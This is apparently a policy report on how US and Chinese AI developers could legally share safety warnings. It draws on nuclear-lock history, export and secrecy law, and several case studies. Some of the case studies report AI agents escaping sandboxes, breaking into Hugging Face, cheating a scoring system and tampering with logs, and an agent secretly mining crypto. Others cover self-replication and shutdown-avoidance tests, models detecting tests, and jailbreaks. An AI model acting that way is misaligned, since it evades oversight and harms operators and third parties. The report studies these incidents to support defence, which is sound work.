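Ding's study, *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), compares how the United States dealt with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan over nuclear weapons safety. He explains the results by how much a technology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn by working with someone who has it. A simple lock needs little of it, so the United States could describe the idea from a distance. Helping with a complicated lock requires engineers from both countries to talk at length about the weapon it is built into. Each side could give away secrets in those talks, so neither will take part unless earlier technical work has built some trust.

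The history of the locks fits this explanation. The combination locks of 1962 covered a socket on the weapon, but Wiesner was already recommending that designers build future locks into a weapon's electronics. The newest locks use microprocessors, and Bellovin infers that they interrupt a path that is essential to detonation. An American could have explained the 1962 locks quickly without saying anything about the bomb, but explaining the newest ones would mean describing the circuits that set it off.

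RAND puts more weight on earlier engagement itself, arguing that contact between experts helped cooperation with the Soviet Union succeed and that the lack of it held back cooperation with China and Pakistan. This explanation fits Pakistan well but China poorly. Chinese scientists first visited Los Alamos in 1978, and in 1988 the laboratory hosted the physicist known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb. By 1994 the Americans had been meeting Chinese nuclear scientists for 16 years and Russian weapons institutes for only about two, yet Russia, not China, signed an agreement on warhead safety. Hecker blames bureaucracy and party politics in Washington for the failure with China, and the sequence of events supports him.

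| Country | Earlier contact | What the United States shared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Occasional meetings | The idea of coded locks | Soviet controls; American influence uncertain |
| France, 1970s | Alliance | Corrections to French designs | Better French controls |
| Russia, 1990s | Laboratory visits from 1992 | Unclassified information on warhead safety and security | Formal agreement in 1994 |
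| China, 1980s and 1990s | Scientific visits from 1978 | Methods for protecting nuclear material | Contact between weapons laboratories ended in 1999 |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Little | Equipment and training | Pakistan says it built its own locks |

Five cases can't settle which explanation is right, because the countries differed in many other ways. For example, Russia's weapons seemed to be in more urgent danger than China's, and Russia had less to learn from American designs. At most, the cases suggest that sharing complicated technology requires contact between experts, and that domestic politics can stop a transfer even when that contact exists.

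### What carries over to AI

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite American and Soviet work on arms control verification, such as satellite monitoring and on-site inspection, as a precedent for cooperation on AI. They call it "not completely analogous" but think the United States and China could similarly exchange methods for testing whether AI models help with biological or chemical weapons.

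The first difficulty is that many AI safety methods also make a model more useful, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Even with nuclear weapons, safety and capability weren't fully separate, because the same series of Chinese tests improved both. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. Much later, he learned that a Chinese test that same week had demonstrated principles for advanced warheads. Another test, in July 1996, demonstrated a safer explosive.

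Some AI safeguards resemble the early locks. A classifier, for example, is separate from the main model, so a developer can explain what the classifier does without discussing how it trained the model. Safeguards built in through training are more like the later locks. If Ding is right, American and Chinese engineers could share the first kind with little trust but would need a working relationship to share the second.

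Negative guidance could also work for AI. A Chinese developer might describe how it confines its agents during tests, and an American one might reply that the download server is a weak point. The American company wouldn't have to reveal its own design, but the Chinese company would have to reveal its defences first. The answers would need limits, because a developer could use a long series of them to work out how to make its AI more capable as well as safer.

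A bigger difference is that governments owned the nuclear weapons, so Kennedy could order locks for American ones and his officials could approach the single government that controlled the Soviet ones. Private companies hold most AI findings, and neither president can add a safeguard to every model by signing a memo. But companies may be able to talk without involving officials. Yang Fujia, the physicist who arranged many of the early visits to China, advised Hecker to come either as a scientist and deal with the weapons academy, or as an official and deal with the government, with "no mixing".

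A lock also depends on its owner keeping possession of the weapon. The developer of an open-weight model gives up control of it on release, and then faces roughly the same problem as securing a seized bomb, which Wiesner couldn't solve in 1962.

The worry that safety measures encourage deployment applies to AI almost unchanged. American generals accepted the locks because the locks let them put weapons in more exposed places, and officials expected Pakistan to respond similarly.

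The Chinese case also shows a drawback of RAND's advice to favour non-technical subjects. Washington chose safeguards for nuclear material because they seemed safe to discuss. But Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked in that area. The programme improved security at civilian sites while the Americans lost contact with the bomb designers. Talks about AI that stick to risk-management procedures could similarly keep policy staff in regular contact without involving the engineers who train the models.

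Public accusations, accurate or not, can do lasting damage to such contacts. The Jeremiah panel confirmed some of the espionage, but the dispute over the Cox Report still blocked cooperation on safety years later, partly because it had shamed the Chinese scientists who would have had to take part. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying models. The agencies may have had good evidence, but an American safety warning would have to go to engineers at those same companies.

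AI developers also have far less time. Los Alamos first received Chinese scientists in 1978, and joint projects on nuclear security began 19 years later. If Chinese models reach a dangerous ability about six months after American ones, a company that starts looking for a Chinese contact only when it makes an alarming discovery will probably be too late. RAND's argument for building relationships early is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, though the experience with China shows that relationships alone may not be enough.

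## What American and Chinese law let a developer tell the other side

Before warning a rival, a developer must check whether its own country's law allows it. Both countries let companies publish most safety findings, but it is harder to tell whether a private message is legal. Under American law that depends mainly on who will receive the message, while under Chinese law it depends more on how officials would classify the contents, which a company often can't predict. Small details can change whether a message is legal, so a company with a specific finding to share would need its own lawyers.

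### What American export controls cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technology as well as goods. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce, operate, maintain or repair a product. A recipe for training a model clearly qualifies. A finding such as "our model misled its testers" probably doesn't, because nobody needs it to build or run anything. *Part 734* of the regulations, which sets their scope, generally exempts information that isn't technology.

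Information that the regulations cover may still not need a licence. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, and anything covered but not on the list gets the label EAR99. An American company can usually send EAR99 information to China without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use is restricted. The list has no entry for AI safety methods, so most safety findings are probably EAR99, if the regulations cover them at all. The exceptions are findings that contain listed information about something else, such as a pathogen or a hacking tool.

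A company can export controlled technology by conveying it to a foreigner in conversation or by letting a foreign visitor inspect equipment that reveals it. Encryption doesn't avoid the rules, because handing over the key requires the same permission as handing over the contents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that China includes Hong Kong for these purposes, so an American developer can't avoid the controls by briefing a researcher there instead of in Beijing.

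### Published findings and drafts

Almost anything an American developer publishes falls outside US export controls. Posting information on a public website counts as publishing it, and so does presenting it at a conference open to anyone interested, as long as the audience is free to pass it on. A developer can therefore put a warning in a public system card, where Chinese developers can read it. Presenting at an invitation-only workshop doesn't count, and some encryption software remains controlled even after it is published.

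The exclusion for fundamental research goes further, because it covers results that are not yet public. The research must be the kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and the researchers must not have accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal ever accepts it. Companies can use this exclusion too, not only universities, but if a company decides to keep a result to itself, that result is subject to the regulations again.

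An author may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, as long as the author means to make it public if it is accepted. An American developer could lawfully show a draft warning to a Chinese academic reviewer before publishing it. The exclusion would not cover test questions that the developer planned to leave out of the paper. A company that wants to publish a warning but share the underlying method only with trusted people therefore has a problem, because the method stays subject to export controls.

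A developer can volunteer to have American officials check its paper for dangerous details first and still keep the exclusion, as long as it follows the result of the review.

### Chinese nationals in American companies

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. BIS determines the country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and it does not treat American permanent residents as foreigners. The rule therefore covers releases to a Chinese citizen who works at an American developer on a temporary visa, but not to one who has a green card.

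The rule rarely matters for ordinary safety findings, because sending EAR99 information to China doesn't usually need a licence. It could matter for a biological or cyber evaluation that contained listed technology. The company might then need a licence to show the results to one of its own engineers.

### The Entity List

The recipient's identity often matters more than the content. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the American government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. American companies need a licence to send them goods, software or technology, and The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reports that BIS is likely to refuse applications. For most listed AI organisations, the requirement covers even EAR99 information, which could otherwise be shared without a licence.

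Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but by June 2026 the government had not done so because officials were trying to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. By then, BIS had not added anyone since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

In June 2026 the Pentagon put Alibaba and Baidu on a different list, of companies it says aid China's military, according to Telegraph India's *US adds BYD, Alibaba, Baidu and other tech giants*. The list imposes no formal sanctions, but it bars the Defense Department from contracting with the companies and, from 2027, from buying their products through third parties. An American developer may still write to Alibaba, though one that sells to the Pentagon might prefer not to.

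| Organisation | Position on the American lists | Effect on an unpublished finding |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Entity List since January 2025 | Licence needed if it contains technology |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Entity List since March 2025 | Same |
| Huawei, SenseTime, iFlytek | Entity List since 2019 | Same |
| DeepSeek | Approved for the Entity List but not added by June 2026 | No Entity List licence needed unless BIS adds it |
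| Alibaba, Baidu | Pentagon list since June 2026 | No licence needed because of this list |

A legally separate subsidiary does not currently share its parent's restrictions unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists it too. A rule BIS adopted in September 2025 would extend those restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of a company in which two listed parties hold 30% and 20%, which the rule would cover because their stakes add up to 50%. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. If it takes effect, an American developer will have to find out who owns a Chinese company before sending it an unpublished finding, which could delay a warning.

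### Model weights and the changes of 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a licence requirement for the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed it, including the entry for model weights.

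The control on model weights never stopped a developer from describing a fault, but it might have stopped one from giving the other company the faulty model to repeat the test, which is the most convincing kind of proof. The control no longer applies, but an American company is unlikely to give a Chinese rival its best model for the sake of a safety warning. Sending the weights to a listed recipient would still require a licence.

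The November rule added controls on computing power instead. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A joint safety laboratory that rented a few dozen chips in a third country would be well below it. The rule does not restrict safety findings themselves.

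### Exemptions that could serve as a model

The United States has already had to let its companies talk to a blacklisted Chinese company. After the government added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, American engineers were unsure what they could say in international meetings on technical standards, and some stopped taking part. Huawei's engineers kept taking part, so the listing risked giving Huawei more influence over the standards. In June 2020, BIS allowed American companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work. It extended the permission to other listed organisations in 2022 and broadened it in 2024.

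The current exemption has two conditions. The technology must have low sensitivity, which includes anything labelled EAR99, or belong to a few named categories, such as certain encryption. Participants must also be working on a published standard or intend to publish the result. A standard can be any document that sets rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, including ways to check that a product complies.

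American developers could therefore probably work with Z.ai on a public definition of an AI incident or a standard form for reporting one. Some subjects RAND recommends, such as "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, might not count as technology and so might not need the exemption. But a private warning about a fault that Z.ai needs to repair is not standards work, even if the developer calls it that.

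A second exemption comes closer to covering safety findings. Since 2022, the American controls on technology for hacking tools have excluded information that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, provided it goes to someone responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix. An American company could use this exemption to tell an unlisted Chinese developer how an attacker might hijack its agents. The exemption probably isn't enough for sharing with Z.ai, which is on the Entity List. It takes the information off one part of the control list, but the information is still subject to the regulations, so the Entity List restrictions apply.

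BIS could combine the two ideas in a new exemption. It might allow EAR99 information about a dangerous fault to go to any developer whose model is likely to have the same fault, including a listed developer, if the sender intended to publish the warning after a repair. This condition would make it harder to pass on commercial secrets in the name of safety. The Huawei precedent suggests that such a change is possible but slow, because the first permission came 13 months after the listing.

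### Classified information and company bans

American officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own test result isn't classified just because it is alarming. It might be classified if the company did the work under a secret government contract, or if the result drew on classified questions supplied by officials. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, information about nuclear weapon design can be restricted no matter who writes it, so a developer that tests its model on the subject can't assume that the results are free to share.

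Other rules bar Americans from giving any kind of help, without permission, with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or with certain foreign military-intelligence work, even if the information they give is not otherwise sensitive. A State Department official has accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, according to The Straits Times. A cautious lawyer might therefore hesitate over a detailed conversation with DeepSeek about cyber safeguards, even though the company is not on the Entity List.

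Companies have added their own bans. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms headquartered in China. OpenAI had cut off API access from China in 2024. These bans limit who may use a product and don't prohibit developers from warning each other about safety problems. But they make a warning harder to check, since Anthropic's terms don't allow a Chinese developer that hears about a fault in Claude to open an account and look for it.

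### Chinese laws on secrets, data and espionage

Chinese developers face at least four laws that could cover a safety finding:

- **The State Secrets Law**, revised in 2024, protects information whose disclosure could harm national security or interests, including some scientific and technological matters. Officials decide what qualifies. A private company's finding is most at risk if it came from work for the government or the military.
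- **The Data Security Law** of 2021 puts extra controls on "important data", which generally needs an official security assessment before it leaves the country. Rules from March 2024 made this easier to apply: a company need not seek an assessment unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that its data is important.
- **The Export Control Law** of 2020 covers technical data as well as goods. Like the American rule on deemed exports, it can apply when a Chinese company gives controlled information to a foreigner without sending anything abroad.
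- **The Counter-Espionage Law**, revised in 2023, goes beyond state secrets and intelligence to any documents or data related to "national security and interests", a phrase it leaves undefined.

None of these laws forbids a Chinese engineer to tell an American one that a model behaved badly in a test, but a company can't be sure what they cover. If an official later decides that the test revealed something about China's national interests, the engineer who shared the result may be personally liable. American law is easier to check in one respect, because a lawyer can look up whether a company is on the Entity List.

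The Data Security Law also requires Chinese companies to get approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body. CAISI is neither, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls through BIS. A Chinese company might reasonably worry that its test logs could end up with BIS.

China also restricts the export of technologies listed in a separate catalogue. In 2020 the government added some kinds of AI, including technology for personalised recommendations. Many people thought the change was aimed at a sale of TikTok. The catalogue could cover a detailed safety method built into such a system, but probably not a short description of how the system failed.

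China has an equivalent of the Entity List. In April 2025 it banned exports of dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce has suspended the ban for two more months from 10 November 2026. The American rule on subsidiaries is on hold for almost the same period, as part of the same trade truce. What companies may send each other in January could therefore depend on tariff negotiations unrelated to AI safety.

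### The rule on security vulnerabilities

China's clearest rule on telling foreigners about a fault is in the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect in September 2021. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. People who find vulnerabilities generally must not publish them before a fix is available, and they may not give undisclosed ones to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

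Under the exception for makers, an engineer at Alibaba who finds a flaw in an American company's software can tell that company, which is the most useful kind of warning. But the engineer can't privately tell a second American company that uses the same software, even though that company may be in just as much danger.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI models. The regulations cover hardware and software, which could easily include an AI agent that attackers can hijack through an email. The regulations fit alignment failures poorly. For example, a model that behaves better when its input looks like a test has a fault, but an attacker doesn't necessarily gain anything from it.

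The two-day duty also matters to Americans who want to warn Chinese developers. Suppose an American developer finds a flaw in open-source software that both countries' agents use, and tells Alibaba. If the flaw affects one of Alibaba's products, Alibaba may have to report it to the Chinese government within two days, perhaps before the American developer has repaired its own systems. The American developer would be wise to finish its repairs before telling Alibaba, or at least to assume that the Chinese government will soon know.

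### The Log4j case

The rule had been in force for less than three months when Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found one of the most serious software flaws in years. It was in Log4j, a free program that huge numbers of other programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. On 24 November 2021, Chen reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j.

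Apache prepared a fix, but by 10 December the flaw was public and attackers around the world were using it. The Chinese ministry said it had learned of the flaw from other security organisations on 9 December, 15 days after Chen's report. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing cyber threat information. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve its reporting.

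Chen was allowed to tell Apache, because Apache made the product. The ministry complained that Alibaba Cloud had not promptly told the ministry as well. The two-day deadline may not have applied, since Alibaba Cloud used Log4j but didn't make it. The penalty was milder than a fine or a prosecution.

Even so, the case probably changed how Chinese companies behave. Alibaba Cloud was publicly embarrassed even though its report to Apache followed normal practice in the security industry and helped protect computers everywhere, including in China. A company in the same position today has good reason to tell the ministry first. It might wait for the ministry's reaction before telling anyone abroad, although the rule doesn't require it to wait.

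Since 1 November 2025, Chinese companies have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, most within four hours and operators of critical infrastructure within one. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into another company's network, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the incident would probably qualify if the damage was large enough. These rules don't forbid the developer from warning foreigners too. But the government would know within hours, and a developer might not want to contact an American company while officials were still deciding what to say.

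### One finding in three forms

In the earlier example, a developer's agents escaped from a closed test through a server meant only for downloading software. Suppose someone had set up the server badly, but its software had no flaw. The developer could share this finding in a public paper, in a short private email to a named developer, or in a private call where its engineers go through the test logs.

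| Form | American developer to an unlisted Chinese one | American developer to Z.ai | Chinese developer to an American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public paper | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if it contains no secret or controlled data |
| Private email with a short warning | Allowed | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Private call with test data | Doubtful | Barred without a licence | Doubtful |

A public paper is the easiest way for both American and Chinese developers to share safety findings. American law treats it as published no matter who reads it, and China has no general ban on publishing AI safety research.

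The email to an unlisted Chinese developer is EAR99 at most, so it should need no licence. For Z.ai, which is listed, the answer depends on whether the advice to "check what your download server can reach" counts as technology. One could argue that it doesn't, because it only describes a mistake, or that it does, because it helps Z.ai operate its test systems safely. A Chinese developer would break no obvious rule by sending the same sentence to an American one, but it would have to consider China's laws on secrets and espionage.

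The call is riskier because the logs may show how the agents attacked the server and how the company's internal systems work. Conversation is also hard to control, since a lawyer can approve an email word by word, but an engineer may answer a good technical question before thinking about export law. Sharing unpublished technology with Z.ai in this way would need a licence.

Chinese law would be much stricter if the agents had exploited an unrepaired flaw in a third company's server software. The Chinese developer could privately tell that company, but it could not tell an American AI developer until the flaw was public, so the law would bar both the email and the call. The paper would generally have to wait for a repair.

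An American developer can warn Z.ai without a licence by posting the two-sentence warning on a public website and then emailing the same text, because the regulations no longer cover the warning once it is public. The need for legal permission therefore depends on the route, and a company that can't send a message privately may still be free to publish it. A warning about an unrepaired flaw would still need to be sent privately.

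### What lawyers are likely to advise

Lawyers will probably advise against some sharing that the law allows. Under American export law, a company can face civil penalties even for accidental violations, and deliberate ones can bring up to 20 years in prison. A lawyer who approves a warning will get little credit if it prevents an accident in China, but will have to explain why the company sent it to a rival if it turns out to contain controlled technology.

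The political climate adds to this caution. After the November rule on chips, Holland & Knight told companies in the AI supply chain to prepare for possible enforcement inquiries, and National Law Review urged exporters to find out who they are really dealing with. Both were writing mainly for companies that sell products, but the same compliance department would probably review an email to Moonshot, and staff who routinely block chip sales to China may view a free safety warning in much the same way.

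Chinese lawyers have less legal guidance. They can tell a client not to give an undisclosed vulnerability to a foreign company that didn't make the product, because the regulations plainly forbid it. But they can point to no rule that clearly forbids or permits an engineer to discuss an alignment failure with someone at Anthropic. The safest advice is to ask an official first or to publish a paper that the company has already checked.

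An American company can ask BIS for an opinion on whether the regulations cover a piece of information. BIS is supposed to answer within 30 days, and a decision on a licence can take 90 days. Those delays are tolerable for a dangerous-capability result that will matter to Chinese developers in six months, but too long when agents are already attacking someone's network. A developer could save time by asking in advance about a standard warning with blanks for the system affected, the kind of failure and the control to check. If BIS agreed that the warning needed no licence, engineers could fill in the blanks during an emergency and send it the same day.

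## Which published warnings have crossed

Publishing is the easiest lawful way to warn a foreign rival, but a published warning helps only if someone at the rival company finds it and acts on it. Several recent warnings were freely available in the other country, and people there read some of them within weeks. Evidence that a developer changed its practices because of a foreign paper is much harder to find.

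### The Fudan self-replication study

An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be hard to switch off, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rank self-replication among the most serious risks. In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024) that two AI systems could already replicate themselves. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, both open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters. They connected each model to an agent scaffold, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer and read the results. They put the system's own files in its working folder, told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device", and did not intervene further. A trial counted as a success only if a separate working copy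 was running at the end.

Qwen succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Llama in five, and neither ever refused. With only ten trials each, Qwen's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and Llama's from 19% to 81%.

The paper's title overstates what the experiment showed. The researchers ordered the systems to copy themselves, supplied the files and gave them control of the computer. The systems didn't have to steal anything or break in anywhere, and anyone could already download both models. In a separate test of whether a system could avoid shutdown, the researchers added code that intercepted the shutdown signal and prompted the system to copy itself first. The study is good evidence that these models could finish a technical task that sometimes took more than 30 steps, but it provides little evidence about whether they would try to escape.

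OpenAI and Google had reported that o1 and Gemini 1.0, which were stronger than the models that passed the Fudan test, could manage only a few of the component tasks of replication, so the American and Fudan tests probably differed. Pan and colleagues said they had mainly followed the American method but improved the scaffold, which made the model plan three steps ahead and state what it still lacked. If the scaffold explains the result, American evaluators had underestimated their own models and badly needed to know, but they had less to worry about if the Fudan task was simply easier. OpenAI could have found out by running o1 in the Fudan scaffold. Outsiders couldn't, because a closed model can't copy weights it has no access to.

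*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports the Fudan team's later tests of 32 models, including some from Microsoft, Google and Meta. Eleven models succeeded, including one with only 14 billion parameters that could run on a personal computer. The team also released its scaffold, which made the test easier to repeat. In another test, it gave systems an unrelated task during which they could discover that people planned to shut them down. In some trials a system copied itself although nobody had told it to, which is closer to a failure of alignment than copying on instruction.

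Both papers appeared in English on a free public website, so American developers could read them immediately. It is unclear whether the first paper influenced OpenAI. In February 2025, two months after that paper came out, OpenAI still judged that its new o3-mini model could do only a few of the component tasks. OpenAI's evaluators may not have seen the Fudan paper, or they may have read it and preferred their own tasks.

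### Alibaba's ROME agent

A published warning can go unnoticed for weeks. In December 2025, a team affiliated with Alibaba and led by Weixun Wang published *Let It Flow*, a long technical paper about ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. Most of the paper explains how the team built and trained ROME, but a section on training data mentions that the agent did things during training that nobody had asked for.

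Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. When the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, they compared the timing with the training logs and found that the traffic consistently coincided with the agent, ROME, using its tools. ROME had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, though its tasks required neither.

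The matching times and logs are good evidence that ROME caused the traffic. The team's explanation that this was a side effect of training that rewards an agent for completing tasks is more speculative. The team responded by building safety training data and a system for testing agents with hazardous tasks. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model.

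The passage drew wide attention only in March 2026, when Alexander Long, who runs the AI company Pluralis, posted about it on X. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), he called it an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report". The team had revised the paper in January, so the passage had been public for between five weeks and three months when Long posted, depending on which version first contained it.

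The incident monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, was no faster than the press. Its entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is dated 7 March, the day Axios covered the story. The entry seems to draw on press coverage, because it mentions a wrongful-death lawsuit that appears in the same Axios article. A monitor that relies on press coverage won't pick up a warning in a technical paper until a journalist reports it. Neither Alibaba nor the research team immediately answered questions from Axios or The Block, so foreign developers had little beyond the paper to go on.

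### DeepSeek's jailbreak figures

Publishing an unflattering result can hurt the company that does it. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* drew attention to a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, worked on its model up to three times as often as on similar models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said an additional "risk control system" had solved the problem. Researchers at the China Media Project tried DeepSeek's website, where they presumed the system was running, and easily persuaded the R1 model to explain how to make fentanyl, anthrax and explosives.

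At least one foreign organisation read DeepSeek's figure closely, but used it as evidence that China shouldn't lead international AI governance. The criticism may be fair, but a Chinese company that sees a rival embarrassed this way has less reason to publish its own figures. The figure would also have been of limited use to an American developer, since it shows how often DeepSeek's safeguards failed but not how to build better ones.

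### The Hugging Face reports

OpenAI's account of the break-in at Hugging Face is a much more detailed warning. OpenAI traces the trouble back to 8 May 2026, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to get online by attacking the server that agents download software from. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unofficial message board.

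| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the download server | An internal OpenAI team saw some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the compromised server offline and reports the flaw | OpenAI and the server software's maker, JFrog |
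| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports | The public |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it learned that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI did not notice the suspicious activity until 19 July.

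A private warning from OpenAI on 26 May would have given other developers eight weeks' notice before its public announcement. But the people at OpenAI who saw the early signs didn't understand how serious they were, so good contacts in China would not have been enough for the company to warn developers there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

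The ROME paper might have helped OpenAI recognise the problem behind its 27 June alarm. From about March, American developers could read in the ordinary news that an agent in training had gone outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that a firewall had detected this first. OpenAI's staff did connect the alarm to an agent test, as Alibaba's team had learned to do, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. Someone who had ROME in mind might have treated the alarm more seriously, although they couldn't have learned from the paper about a message board shared by hundreds of agents. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether anyone involved had read about ROME, but if they had, it didn't change the decision.

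A Chinese engineer could learn from the reports of 26 August to look for impossible training tasks, passwords shared between agents, and download servers that connect to the internet. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses on its commercial products would have caught the agents, but it wasn't using that monitoring in the tests. The internal research model that did most of the hacking had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so it may have learned during training that such methods worked. A developer that finds a leak in its training environment would therefore be wise to check the model as well as repair the leak.

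OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on any task in the cybersecurity test. They then spent days trying to make the test's scoring system accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

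METR thinks outsiders need more information than this. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. These findings would be the most useful to a Chinese developer, which needs to know whether its own training methods could cause the same misbehaviour, but they are also the hardest to publish without revealing how OpenAI trains its models. Because a full investigation could take weeks or months, METR suggests releasing basic facts sooner.

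Chinese officials may have noticed the reports. On 14 September, less than three weeks after they appeared, a Chinese standards committee published a new version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the framework warns of models that acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and conceal their abilities, and warns that weak monitoring or isolation could allow agents to act outside their intended limits. These warnings closely match what happened at OpenAI, but they match ROME almost as well, and the committee had probably written much of the document before August. The research firm SemiAnalysis says the framework also does not oblige developers to do anything once a model becomes more capable.

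The Chinese developer Z.ai had a particular reason to follow the case. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events from the attack.

### American results repeated in China

Chinese academics read some American safety findings, sometimes soon after publication. The first Fudan paper, from December 2024, discusses an OpenAI evaluation published that same month. Pan and colleagues applied the American method to a Chinese model and reached a more alarming conclusion. They also likened their shutdown test to a published account of how Anthropic's Claude had responded when told it would be shut down. However, these researchers worked at a university rather than at a company that could change a model.

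Alignment failures that Western researchers reported first seem to occur in Chinese models too. In a study of roughly 100 pages, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for a range of safety problems. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reported that their results resembled those of Western laboratories. The study was a broad survey, so it is weaker confirmation than an exact repetition of one experiment. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, a Singapore laboratory has since found that several Chinese models can detect when they are being tested.

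Clark's article is also evidence that Chinese safety research has reached an American frontier developer. Clark, a senior person at Anthropic, had read a long Chinese safety study and described it to his subscribers. This does not establish whether Anthropic changed any of its tests as a result.

Engineers at Chinese companies read American research when it helps them build products. In *Let It Flow*, Wang's team at Alibaba adapts two methods for training coding agents, Agentless from the University of Illinois and SWE-RL from Meta. The team says it derived its three categories of safety problem from its own logs. One paper can't show how Alibaba's engineers choose what to read, but it suggests they look abroad for ways to make an agent more capable, and may have begun to think hard about this kind of safety problem only after their own firewall raised alerts.

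### How much Chinese developers publish

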